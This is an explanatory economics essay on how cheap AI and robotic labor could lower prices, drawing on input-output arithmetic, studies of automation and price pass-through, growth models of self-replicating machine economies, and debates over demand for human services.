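Rapid growth could easily raise the return investors require that far. Suppose an investor can put money into either a bakery or a factory whose robots build more factories. If the factory earns 30 percent a year, nobody will finance the bakery's ovens for 3.5 percent. The bakery has to offer a similar return, which it can do only by charging more for bread.

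Savers would also ask for more. People who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to postpone spending, so they need a high return to save. A standard formula is

required return = impatience + γ × growth of consumption

where γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to people as they get richer. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites a survey of more than 200 economists whose average answer for γ was 1.35. With 1 percent for impatience, consumption growth of 2 percent a year gives a required return of 3.7 percent. Growth of 11 percent a year gives 15.9 percent, about enough to double the payment for capital.

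Falling machine prices add another cost. If a baker buys an oven for $10,000 and the same model sells for $8,000 a year later, she has lost $2,000 before any wear. Unless she puts off buying until oven prices stop falling, she has to recover that loss from her customers. So while machine prices are falling by 20 percent a year, using a machine may cost no less than before.

Demand for capital is already growing quickly. The five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, and *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites forecasts of roughly twice that for 2026. After AGI arrives, Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. He expects this to raise the prices of physical goods at first, even though the technology that could eventually make them cheap would already exist.

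The required return may eventually fall. Once the economy has built most of the machines it can profitably use, growth slows and investors have fewer attractive alternatives to investing in the bakery. While returns are high, producers can also adapt by choosing cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years ties up money that could earn more elsewhere.

### What machine labor would cost

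Machine labor requires capital, so it can't be completely free. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (May 2026) estimates that replacing a worker with robots and computing would cost about 8 percent of the current wage.

In this estimate, a $30,000 robot body that works almost around the clock does the physical work of about four people who each earn $70,000 a year. An AI server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data center, does the mental work of about 130 people. Replacing a warehouse worker therefore takes about $7,500 worth of robot hardware and $3,300 worth of computing hardware, while replacing an accountant takes only the computing hardware.

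The annual cost depends on the return investors require. At a return of 25 cents a year per dollar of hardware, replacing the warehouse worker costs about $2,700 a year, or 4 percent of the wage. In a very fast-growing economy, the return might be 75 cents, and the cost would be 12 percent of the wage for the warehouse worker and 3.5 percent for the accountant. Binder's 8 percent lies between those two figures because his model uses the high returns of such an economy to value hardware.

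In the invented economy, paying 8 percent of the old wage instead of nothing changes the results only slightly. The price of food falls by 49 percent instead of 53 if no other income changes. If capital goods, including robots, also become cheaper, it falls by 74 percent instead of 75. If the yearly payment for other capital then doubles, it falls by 56 percent instead of 60.

The robot's price is a forecast. Advanced humanoid robots cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, although the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500 and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-size one for $20,000. Binder reasons that mass production should make robots much cheaper because their parts are similar to those in cars. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimates that robot costs have recently fallen by 40 percent a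 year, faster than the 15 to 20 percent it had forecast. At 40 percent a year, a $100,000 robot would cost $30,000 in less than two and a half years.

The amount of computing needed to match a human brain is much less certain. Binder uses a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that a million billion calculations per second are probably enough, but the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If the true requirement were 100 times higher, a server would replace only 1.3 workers. The server rents for about $140,000 a year, so replacing each worker would cost $108,000, more than the wage.

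Binder also considers a case in which robots and computing both cost ten times as much as in his main estimate. Machine labor might then cost 80 percent of the wage, and the price of food would fall by only 11 percent if no other income changed. But Binder expects the cost of machine labor to fall quickly.

### American consumer spending

We can apply the same arithmetic to actual spending, again changing only the payment for labor. In Samuels and Senel's data, US workers receive 48.0 cents of each dollar that American households spend. Free labor in the United States would therefore cut consumer prices by 48 percent on average, and machine labor at 8 percent of the wage would cut them by 44 percent. If foreign producers automated too, prices would fall by about 54 and 50 percent, respectively, based on the earlier estimate of the labor in imports.

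The fall in price would vary widely around the average. Based on Giannoni and Mertens's shares, a household that spends $1,500 a month on housing and $500 in restaurants would save $230 on housing and $346 on meals if labor were free.

Capital goods would fall in price more than consumer goods because they contain more labor. By the earlier estimate, consumer prices would fall by about 62 percent once the wages of the people who make capital goods are counted. They would fall somewhat further if owners accepted the same percentage return on cheaper capital, since that return would amount to less money.

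We can't repeat the full calculation for the real economy, because the data don't separate the return on machines, which falls with their price, from rent and pure profit, which don't have to fall. Baqaee notes that US capital income is about 35 percent of GDP, while investment is about 20 percent. Automation could make investment goods cheaper without reducing the remaining 15 percent or so that goes to owners.

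### When producers change their methods

The calculations so far keep recipes fixed. If labor cost a tenth as much, bakeries would use more of it wherever it could save something more expensive. A bakery might have machine workers sort damaged grain, repair old ovens instead of replacing them, or bake in small batches to waste less flour.

Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 0.5 means that when labor becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to other inputs, producers use 0.5 percent more labor relative to those inputs. If the elasticity σ is constant, the price of food is

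price = (0.531w¹⁻ᵠ + 0.469)^(1/(1−σ)), with φ = σ

where w is the cost of labor as a fraction of its old level. The table shows the results when the prices of other inputs stay fixed.

| Elasticity | Fall in price if labor is 90% cheaper | Fall in price if labor is free | Labor's share of the price after a 90% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed recipe) | 48% | 53% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 78% | 26% |
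| 1 | 71% | 100% | 53% |

Prices fall least with a fixed recipe, because producers change their methods only when that saves money. With an elasticity of 1, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case, producers use just enough extra labor to offset its lower price, so labor's share of the cost stays the same even though the physical recipe changes. Lawrence Klein showed this in 1952, according to *Nonlinear Domar aggregation over transforming production networks* (2024). With this elasticity, free labor would make food free, since producers could replace almost all the wheat with more work. That is impossible, so an elasticity of 1 can't hold for a change this large.

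Measured elasticities are usually below 1. *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance* (Nakano and Nishimura 2026) estimates one elasticity for each of 174 US industries. The average is 0.49, and 86 percent are below 1. The estimates are noisy, since 14 percent are zero or negative, and a negative elasticity would mean that producers use less of an input when it becomes relatively cheaper. But an earlier paper by Nakano and Nishimura, *Productivity propagation with networks transformation* (2019), cites tests that reject an elasticity of 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, for most detailed industries.

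These estimates come from ordinary price changes. Nobody has observed how a bakery responds when labor becomes 90 percent cheaper, and part of the response would come from firms that don't exist yet. Baqaee reports that new suppliers replacing old ones can plausibly account for about half of Belgium's productivity growth between 2002 and 2018. An input-output table of existing suppliers can't predict savings of this kind.

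### Hulten's theorem and its limits

In 1978, the economist Charles Hulten proved that, for small changes in a competitive economy, most of these details don't matter:

percentage change in total output = (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × percentage change in its productivity

If an industry with sales equal to 4 percent of GDP becomes 1 percent more productive, total output rises by 0.04 percent. When an improvement affects only labor, the gain is weighted by labor's pay as a share of GDP instead of by sales. The calculation doesn't require knowing the supply chains or the elasticities, because in a competitive economy every buyer values one more unit of a good at its price, so moving a few units between buyers doesn't change total output.

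For large changes, the weights themselves move. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, show that a better approximation uses the average of the weights before and after the change. Their example is oil, which is a small part of total spending but hard to replace. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8 percent of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6 percent in 1979, as supply fell and prices soared. They estimate the fall in supply at 13 percent relative to trend. Hulten's theorem with the 1972 weight gives a loss of

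0.13 × 1.8% = 0.23%

of world output. With the average weight of 4.7 percent, the loss is 0.61 percent, almost three times as large.

When labor becomes abundant, the correction instead makes the estimated price change smaller. With an elasticity of 0.5, labor's share of the price of food falls from 53 to 26 percent when labor becomes 90 percent cheaper. Using the old share throughout gives a 71 percent fall in price, the same as in the Cobb-Douglas case. Using the average of the old and new shares gives 60 percent, close to the exact answer of 59 percent.

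Losing some of an input that is hard to replace hurts an economy more than gaining the same amount helps it. EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* gives the example of electricity. As labor becomes cheap, the inputs that machines can't make more of take up a growing share of costs, and each further improvement in machine labor matters less. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, call the tasks that hold back production "weak links".

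This has happened before on a smaller scale, as industries with slow productivity growth took up a growing share of US spending. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that this shift, which underlies Baumol's cost disease, reduced productivity growth by a total of 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014.

Hulten's theorem can fail even for small changes if markets don't work well. When firms have market power, a good's price no longer equals its cost, so sales are the wrong weight. Borrowing can also make the theorem fail. In the model of *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026), it holds only if debt costs nothing in every industry, and trouble in an industry with small sales can do a lot of damage.

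Automation also changes the weights by moving spending from workers to machines. In Jackson and Kanik's model (*How Automation that Substitutes for Labor Affects Production Networks*, 2019), better machines lower the wages of the workers they could replace, which makes firms slower to replace them. The fewer other jobs these workers can find, the more their wages fall and the longer the switch takes. Making robots 10 percent better hardly affects the price of food at first, when robots are a small part of costs, but affects it much more once they do most of the work.

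## Have cost savings reached prices so far?

Cheaper production has lowered prices in the past. Across 40 countries, the average industry's price fell 2.7 percent a year relative to wages between 1995 and 2009, and more than half of that fall came from cheaper inputs. There is much less evidence about AI. American industries that used the most AI raised their prices more slowly than other industries in 2022 and 2023, but AI probably wasn't the main reason.

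### How improvements add up along a supply chain

Suppose every industry in the invented economy can make the same output with 1 percent less of everything it uses, including labor. If wages, rents and payments for capital don't change, the price of services falls by 1.25 percent. One percentage point comes from the service firms' own improvement and the rest from their suppliers' lower prices. Food prices fall by 1.72 percent, because food producers buy more from other firms.

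These numbers are the industries' output multipliers. An output multiplier is the total value of sales, at all stages of the supply chain, behind one dollar of a product. For food it is the $1.72 calculated earlier. Each of those sales pays for a step of production that someone can improve, so a product with a longer supply chain should become cheaper faster:

expected price change = −(average yearly improvement) × (output multiplier)

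McNerney, Savoie and colleagues (2018), in *How production networks amplify economic growth*, tested this prediction on 35 industries in each of 40 countries. They measured prices relative to each country's average hourly wage, so a falling price means an hour's pay buys more of the product, even if the price in shops has gone up.

The average industry improved by 1.0 percent a year, so each additional 1.0 in the multiplier should have made prices fall 1.0 percentage point a year faster. They actually fell 1.6 points faster, because industries with long supply chains also made larger improvements of their own. The link between higher multipliers and faster price declines remained when McNerney and colleagues randomly shuffled the improvements among industries.

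The table splits the price changes of some industries into the part that came from the industry itself and the part from its suppliers. The figures are averages across countries, in percent a year.

| | Output multiplier | Effect of own improvement | Effect of input prices | Price relative to wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum products | 3.66 | +1.05 | −0.73 | +0.32 |
| Electrical and optical equipment | 3.55 | −2.66 | −3.00 | −5.66 |
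| Food, drink and tobacco | 3.44 | −0.27 | −2.78 | −3.05 |
| Construction | 3.19 | +0.48 | −1.71 | −1.23 |
| Retail | 2.43 | −1.54 | −1.24 | −2.78 |
| Health and social work | 2.29 | +0.59 | −1.10 | −0.51 |

Food makers barely improved their own production, but food still became 3 percent cheaper a year relative to wages because its inputs became cheaper. Cheaper inputs also outweighed falling productivity in construction and health care. In 64 percent of the industries, input prices contributed more to the fall in price relative to wages than the industry's own improvement did.

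The multiplier predicts averages much better than individual prices. It explains 75 percent of the variation between groups of about 45 industries but, according to the first version of McNerney and colleagues' paper, only 13 percent of the variation between single industries. The predictions improve over longer periods because good and bad years cancel out.

McNerney and colleagues can't tell how much of their cost savings firms passed on, because they calculate an industry's own improvement from its prices, as the part of a price change that wages and input prices don't explain. If a bakery cut its costs and kept all the savings as profit, the calculation would show no improvement. In the first version of the study, they ran a stricter test, using data from the first ten years to forecast price changes in the last four. The forecasts matched the actual changes fairly well once the researchers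 allowed for the faster improvement of industries with long supply chains.

AI could also lower the prices of different products than past improvements did. In the invented economy, a general 1 percent improvement lowers the price of food more than the price of services. But if only labor becomes 1 percent cheaper, the price of services falls by 0.72 percent and the price of food by 0.53 percent, because services contain more labor. Manufactured goods gained the most from 1995 to 2009, partly because they have long supply chains. Cheap machine labor could make the most difference to the prices of legal advice and restaurant meals, which have been slow to fall.

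### Factory machines and computers

Automation's effect on prices is hard to measure because firms often buy machines for reasons that also affect their prices. For example, a factory that expects strong demand might automate and charge more at the same time.

In *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem with data from 1995 to 2017 on French manufacturers that import machinery. They took a foreign machine maker's gains in market share in other European countries as a sign that its machines had become better or cheaper. The machine maker's existing French customers then automated more than similar firms with other suppliers, for a reason unrelated to demand for their own products.

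Automation lowered consumer prices and raised profits. An earlier version of the study, *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?*, estimates that a 10 percent increase in automation lowered prices by about 0.5 percent and raised sales by 3.7 percent, employment by 2.8 percent and profits by 7.8 percent.

If a hypothetical firm with $100 million in sales and $10 million in profit automated 10 percent more, its customers would save about $500,000 on what they already bought, and its profit would rise by $780,000. Some of the extra profit would come from customers who switched from competitors, so these numbers don't give an exact pass-through rate. But they fit the study's conclusion that firms passed on some of the savings and kept the rest.

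The machines in the French study include industrial robots, automatic conveyor belts and computer-controlled tools. Research on robots alone has mostly measured jobs and wages. Aghion and colleagues note that little is known about how investment in such machines affects prices.

Computers took a long time to show up in economic statistics. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity data. According to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), economists took about 13 years to agree that information technology was contributing a great deal. By then, making and buying it accounted for more than a quarter of US economic growth.

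Part of the delay came from the statistics. During the 1990s, US agencies expanded their use of a method that estimates how much buyers pay for features such as speed and memory. If a new computer costs the same as last year's model but is twice as fast, the method counts this as a fall in price. Economists found strong evidence that the computer industry had become more productive, but only limited evidence that the industries using computers gained anything beyond the value of the equipment. Computers therefore seem to have helped buyers mainly by becoming cheaper and better.

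### Prices in industries that use AI

*Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether cost savings from AI have reached prices. It uses data on 61 private US industries from 1997 to 2023 to check whether price trends changed in 2022 in the industries that used the most AI.

Highfill and Samuels measure AI use with Census Bureau business surveys. They rank 19 broad sectors by the share of firms that reported using or testing AI in 2022, and call the top quarter AI-intensive. These sectors are information, real estate and rental, professional and technical services, company management, and education, and they contain 11 of the 61 industries.

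Prices in the AI-intensive industries rose by 2.3 percent a year in 2022 and 2023, compared with 1.2 percent before. But price growth in the other industries jumped from 2.2 to 5.6 percent. Price growth therefore increased by about 2.3 percentage points less in the AI-intensive industries than in the others.

The study also estimates how much each kind of cost contributed to this gap. The table shows the results in percentage points a year. The first column ranks sectors by AI use in 2022, and the second by AI use in 2018. The productivity row is the part of the gap that input costs don't explain.

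| | AI use in 2022 | AI use in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | −1.13 | −1.52 |
| Capital | +0.98 | +0.50 |
| Materials | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| Purchased services | +0.18 | −0.27 |
| Energy | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Productivity | −2.12 | −0.87 |
| **Output price** | **−2.28** | **−2.41** |

Labor and materials together account for 1.32 of the 2.28 points in the first column. But higher capital costs, which in these accounts include profits, offset most of that. Owners may therefore have kept much of what their firms saved on labor, though the estimate for capital is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

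The price gap is similar in both columns, but productivity accounts for most of it in the first and about a third of it in the second. The only difference between the two groups of sectors is that education replaced finance in 2022, so an explanation based on productivity depends heavily on one sector and is not very reliable.

There are also good reasons to doubt that AI caused the gap. In the AI-intensive industries, the contribution of labor costs to price growth fell only slightly, from 1.07 to 0.94 points a year. In the other industries it rose from 0.87 to 1.86 points, mostly because of pay for workers without a degree. So almost nine tenths of the labor effect comes from rising costs in industries that used less AI.

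The method assumes that events such as a surge in inflation affect both groups equally, which is unlikely for 2022 and 2023. Before 2022, materials and energy cost the other industries about 28 percent of their revenue but the AI-intensive ones only 6 percent, so an increase in the price of oil or steel would have affected the other industries much more.

AI use was also too limited to easily explain such a large effect. Only 5.2 percent of businesses reported using AI in 2022, and a sector needed just over 7 percent to qualify as AI-intensive. Even if the firms using AI were unusually large and produced a fifth of their industries' output, they would have had to slow their own price growth by more than 11 points a year to slow their industries' by 2.28 points.

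Highfill and Samuels say that they have not shown cause and effect. They weight every industry equally, whatever its size, and they have only 22 observations of AI-intensive industries after 2021, from 11 industries over two years. The prices they use also include what businesses charge each other, so they don't directly measure what households pay.

Much more AI is in use now. According to TechInformed, just over 21 percent of US businesses reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, February 2026) found that productivity had grown faster in industries that adopted more AI. But AI adoption explained little of the recent improvement in overall US productivity, and most of that improvement came from a few industries.

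### Why savings can take years to arrive

Even if AI has already lowered costs, prices may not have caught up, because firms review their prices only from time to time. If a random quarter of firms do so every three months, almost a third still charge the old price after a year.

Supply chains add to the delay. A bakery can't pass on a saving on flour until the mill lowers its price, and the supermarket has to wait for the bakery. If each of the three firms renegotiates its prices once a year, at unrelated times, a saving is delayed six months on average at each firm and takes about a year and a half to get from the mill to the shopper.

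Adopting AI can also raise firms' costs before it lowers them. Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, explains that firms have to clean up their data, train workers and reorganize jobs, often while running the old system alongside the new one.

Once costs fall, a firm with few competitors may keep the savings instead of lowering its prices. Lenzu points out that large firms have adopted AI more than small ones, which could strengthen their market power, and that pricing software can learn to keep prices high without an agreement between sellers. But AI could also make it easier for customers to compare prices and for new firms to enter a market.

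*When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (Tadigotla, 2026) simulated two competing AI providers whose pricing software learned by trial and error. When their costs fell by 30 percent, one provider passed on 56 percent of the reduction and the other 44 percent. This simple simulation shows that incomplete pass-through is possible, but not that real AI companies behave this way. Tadigotla notes that the actual price of using AI models has fallen sharply.

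Rising profits can also look like falling costs. Economists often measure a firm's productivity by its revenue, because they don't know how much it physically produced. Suppose a shop uses AI to write better advertisements and can then charge 5 percent more for the same shoes. Its measured productivity rises even though it has no savings to pass on. Lenzu cites early evidence that firms use AI more for marketing and customer support than for production, so this measurement error could be common.

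Average prices can mislead in the opposite direction. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) models a market for legal services in which some clients allow AI on their cases and others don't. Suppose an expensive law firm bills half its hours at $600 to clients who allow AI and the other half at $900 to clients who forbid it. If the first group moves to a cheaper firm that uses AI, the expensive firm's average rate rises from $750 to $900, even though no client pays more and some pay less.

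Price statistics can miss improvements in quality too. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, argue that official indexes understate how quickly AI is becoming cheaper. Their correction divides the price by a measure of what the system can do:

quality-adjusted price = observed price ÷ capability

If a subscription stays at $20 a month while the system becomes twice as capable, the quality-adjusted price falls by half, but an index that ignores quality shows no change. This problem also affects studies of AI-intensive industries. If the statistics overstate the price of the AI that firms buy, they count some of AI's improvement as productivity growth at those firms.

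### How AI investment can raise prices

Companies are building data centers now, but many of the savings will come later. Meanwhile, the builders compete with everyone else for chips, electricity and construction workers. According to Lenzu, investment by the five largest US data center companies rose by more than 65 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025, compared with 9 percent at the other companies in the S&P 500. Most AI data centers need at least a gigawatt of power, five to ten times as much as existing ones.

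Prices may also rise if people who expect AI to make them richer spend more today, before the economy can produce more. Lenzu concludes that AI reduces inflation in the short run only if it raises productivity by more than it raises the cost of inputs.

Input-output tables help show how much these pressures matter for particular products. Energy accounted for 3.7 cents of the American grocery dollar in 2023. If data centers raised energy costs by a fifth and sellers passed on the whole increase, groceries would cost about 0.7 percent more. Because wages made up 47.1 cents, a 1.6 percent fall in labor costs would cancel the increase.

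Electronics are more exposed, because phones and laptops use some of the same kinds of components as data centers. Suppose memory chips make up 15 percent of the cost of a phone. If demand from data centers doubled the price of those chips, the phone would cost 15 percent more to make. Labor's share of electronics is about 55 percent, so labor costs would have to fall by more than a quarter to offset the increase.

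## Would cheap machine labor bring abundance?

Lower prices can't give everyone more unless the economy also produces more. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, after a slower start. If he is right, manufactured goods could become plentiful for everyone within about a decade. But machines can do little to increase the supply of some things, such as land near the sea, and economists disagree about how much people will still pay for human labor.

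### How fast machines could make more machines

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Suppose an automated economy makes only machines and electricity. For each machine it makes in a year, a factory needs half a machine and half a unit of electricity. A power plant needs two machines for each unit of electricity, so half a unit takes one machine. Making one new machine a year therefore requires one and a half machines already at work. If a tenth of all machines wear out every year,

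growth rate = 1/1.5 − 0.10 = 0.57

or 57 percent a year, and the economy doubles in about a year and a half.

It can grow this fast only with the right mix of machines. An economy with 3 million machines should put 1 million in factories and 2 million in power plants, which lets it build 2 million new machines a year. If it starts with 2 million in factories and 1 million in power plants, it has enough electricity to build only 1 million, and three quarters of its factory machines stand idle.

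Binder did this calculation for 402 industries, using the 2017 US input-output tables and data on the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. He found that a fully automated economy using American production methods could double its output roughly every year, and he got comparable results for other advanced economies. Making the robots and chips that replace workers ten times as expensive barely slows growth, because they are such a small part of total output. Allowing for the time it takes to build factories slows growth more, but output still doubles in well under two years.

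Today's economy can't grow like this because nobody would be there to work in the extra factories. People therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of what they invest goes to replacing worn-out equipment. An economy that could manufacture its workers would have a reason to invest much more.

The estimate assumes that machines can do every job in the supply chains that make machines. It includes no other new technology and keeps the production methods of 2017, which companies designed around human workers. Binder therefore thinks the true growth rate would be higher. But the estimate also ignores the rising cost of raw materials as mines and wells run down.

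An economy growing at top speed would mostly make machinery, metals, energy and factories, so doubling its output would not necessarily double what households can buy. If it reinvested only half its output, that output would double every 20 months, according to Binder, and so would the flow of goods and services to households. After five years, households would be getting eight times as much.

### The first few years

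No country has the right mix of machines yet. The United States makes plenty of consumer goods but few robots, and the machine tools needed to build more robots are scarce. Binder models the transition with a simpler, 71-sector version of the tables and finds that total output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, because power plants take a lot of capital and the industry is already large. Robot production would grow from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years.

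Households might notice little abundance in this period. Physical goods would at first become more expensive, and more people might work in factories than before.

Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings. If the first doubling took four years, the second two, and later ones 20 months each, output would grow tenfold in a little over eight years. This fits Binder's estimate of a decade or so after full automation. People would probably want more by then, including custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care.

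Laws could slow this down, but Binder argues that they could not stop it, because any state or country that allowed the robots would become much richer than its neighbors. That is a prediction about politics that can't be tested with input-output tables.

### Land and energy

Running out of minerals would probably not stop the growth. Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, so Binder finds that even large increases in its costs would have little effect. A small share can still matter a lot when an input is hard to replace, as oil was in the 1970s. Oil is also the resource that Binder expects to run short. Cheap oil reserves would be gone once the economy had grown severalfold. Coal and natural gas would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would severely damage the climate. At today's costs, an economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would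 take closer to two years than one to double.

Land once limited growth much more severely. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) traces this through six centuries of English wages and population. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved the population and wages rose substantially, because each remaining worker had more land. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630, both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels.

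A simple version of their model is

output = A × Zᵅ × L¹⁻ᵅ

where A is productivity, Z is land, L is labor and α measures how much production depends on land. If α is 0.5, doubling the number of workers on the same land raises output by only 41 percent. If α is 0.1, it raises output by 87 percent.

Coal and steam power later eased this limit. Bouscasse and colleagues infer from the modest rise in land rents after 1760 that production had come to depend much less on land, and they attribute much of the faster growth of the Industrial Revolution to this change. Productivity growth also rose, but only from about 2 percent to about 5 percent *per decade*.

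Robots could similarly end production's dependence on workers, and producers may find more ways to use less land. But coal could replace a forest only because people wanted heat and didn't care where it came from, whereas a family that wants to live by the sea won't accept land elsewhere as a substitute. Automation could reduce demand for some expensive places, since people without jobs don't need to live near offices, but it could also give more people the money and time to live where they like.

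### Slow industries and weak links

If machines make goods much faster but can't provide some services, those services will limit how much better off people become. Suppose half of all workers make goods and half provide services that only people can provide, and factories then become 100 times as productive. The elasticity of substitution between goods and services is assumed to be 0.5, so households respond only weakly when goods become cheaper. The table shows the results, with all amounts equal to 1 before the change.

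| | Workers stay where they are | Workers can change jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | 100 | 18 |
| Services | 1 | 1.8 |
| Overall standard of living | 2.0 | 3.3 |

People end up only about three times better off, even though factories are 100 times as productive. When workers can change jobs, ten elevenths of them provide services, and services take up ten elevenths of all spending. This is the Baumol effect described earlier. People are better off when workers leave the most productive industry, because if the workers stayed, people would get goods they hardly want instead of services they do want.

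The example follows a model in the *Supplemental Appendix* to Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*. The paper estimates how much AI could raise productivity in 65 US industries over the next decade. The gains are largest in knowledge-intensive services and smallest in industries with a lot of manual work. AI could raise productivity growth across the whole economy by up to 0.9 percentage points a year.

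Productivity gains differ by industry because AI can help with more of the work in some industries than in others. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* puts the share of tasks exposed to AI at 50 to 80 percent in the most exposed sectors, but about 10 to 30 percent in sectors with a lot of physical work, such as farming, mining and construction. The gains also spread through supply chains. OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the research, adds each sector's direct gains to the savings from cheaper inputs, then subtracts the Baumol effect. Filippucci and colleagues find that the Baumol effect stays small if workers and capital can move freely between industries, or if households readily buy more of whatever becomes cheaper.

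These estimates are for AI that helps people work, not for AGI. Filippucci and colleagues assume, based on seven studies of tools used between 2020 and 2023, that AI makes workers 30 percent more productive at the tasks it can help with. The pattern across industries could also reverse. Software helps lawyers more than farmers, but once robots can do physical work, productivity may grow faster in factories and on farms than in some personal services.

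Jones and Tonetti study a similar problem within industries. Making a product takes many tasks, and doing one of them infinitely well doesn't help much if the others stay slow. In the simplest case, where every task is essential and workers can move freely between tasks, automating half of all work lets the same number of people produce at most twice as much. Automating 95 percent lets them produce up to 20 times as much, and 99 percent, up to 100 times. Most of the possible gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

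Jones and Tonetti find that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have had essentially no productivity growth through 2023, even though the machines they already used kept improving. They expect growth to rise very slowly, eventually reaching at least 5 percent a year. In their projection, output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 percent higher in 2060.

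Output over the next 75 years is very similar in two versions of their model. In one, machines eventually do everything and growth explodes. In the other, people keep a few tasks forever and growth ends up slow.

Binder draws a much more optimistic conclusion from the same arithmetic. If people still had to do one task in 20, he writes, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and by then machines would probably be able to do the remaining tasks. The two forecasts differ mainly because Binder starts from nearly complete automation, while Jones and Tonetti assume it arrives gradually, at a pace based on history. Their historical estimate is uncertain because they asked ChatGPT how many tasks machines had taken over, and they warn that better data could change their results. The past pace of automation will also be a poor guide if AI learns to do most jobs within a few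 years.

### Will people still pay for people?

Some tasks may stay with people even if machines can do them. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects rich countries to spend more on what he calls the relational sector, the goods and services that people value partly because a person took part. He includes art, nursing, teaching, childcare, therapy and hospitality. In Patel's interview, he described a doctor who leaves everything to machines except delivering the diagnosis and comforting the patient. The job would belong to the relational sector if patients were willing to pay more for a person to do those things.

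The argument relies on how spending changes as people get richer. Imas cites a 2021 study by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute over 75 percent of the historical shift between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. He also points out that the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth in 2022, and that the gap was much larger for things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

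Imas and his colleague Graelin Mandel tested part of this idea by asking people to bid on art prints. People bid 44 percent more for a human-made print if it was the only copy than if there were many. For an AI-made print, being the only copy added 21 percent. Imas thinks people see anything made with AI as easy to reproduce, however few copies exist. In Patel's interview, Imas described a comparison between one copy and 500 and said the number of copies made no difference for AI art, which doesn't match the 21 percent in his essay. Either way, the experiment is about owning something rare, so it can't show how much more people would pay for a human nurse.

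Other experiments suggest that people care less about human involvement when they have to pay for it. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), many studies have found that people rate the same painting or piece of music lower when they think a machine made it. But *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (Porter, 2025) describes research by Martin Abel and Reed Johnson at Bowdoin College, who found that many people say they value human work yet seem unwilling to pay more for it.

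To test this, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) created a small market with 1,025 participants in *Creative destruction*. Some participants designed computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, and others decided how much to pay to play them. An AI also designed games by itself. In the first of three studies, players offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. In a later study, games by professional designers and other creative workers also did worse than the AI's.

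Telling players whether a human or an AI had designed a game made no clear difference to their offers. Across the studies, they offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they weren't told and 6.0 cents more when they were. Players who weren't told couldn't guess which games were human-designed, so their offers didn't reflect a preference for AI or human work.

This result is compatible with the art-print experiment, because a computer game involves no contact with its designer and anyone can copy it. Together, the two experiments suggest that people may pay extra for a rare object made by a person, but not for everything a person helped make. Neither experiment tested care or teaching, which employ far more people than art does. Imas says economists lack the data to tell which jobs people would pay to keep human.

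Trammell accepts that rich people spend more on human work than poor people do, but doubts that this will keep its share of spending high as technology advances. His essay for Forethought explains why with a formula for how much satisfaction people get from machine-made goods, K, and human services, L:

satisfaction = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

N limits how much satisfaction people can get from the machine-made goods available at the time. If nobody invents anything new, N stays fixed, and people lose interest in more of the same goods. If inventors keep creating new goods, N rises. The table shows the share of spending that goes to human services in both cases, assuming that L stays at 1, N starts at 10, and prices reflect how much people value a little more of each good or service.

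| Machine-made goods (K) | Nothing new to buy (N = 10) | New goods keep pace (N = K) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

Trammell thinks history looks more like the last column. People invented new goods such as cars and smartphones, whereas an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that they would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Arts, entertainment and recreation now account for only 1.1 percent of US GDP, and wages in that sector for less than 0.6 percent. Similarly, original Coca-Cola's share of US soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today as companies introduced new drinks, even though nobody else can sell the original.

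He also expects time to become a bigger obstacle. Watching a play with human actors takes an evening, and people might turn down even a free one if machines can offer something much better to do.

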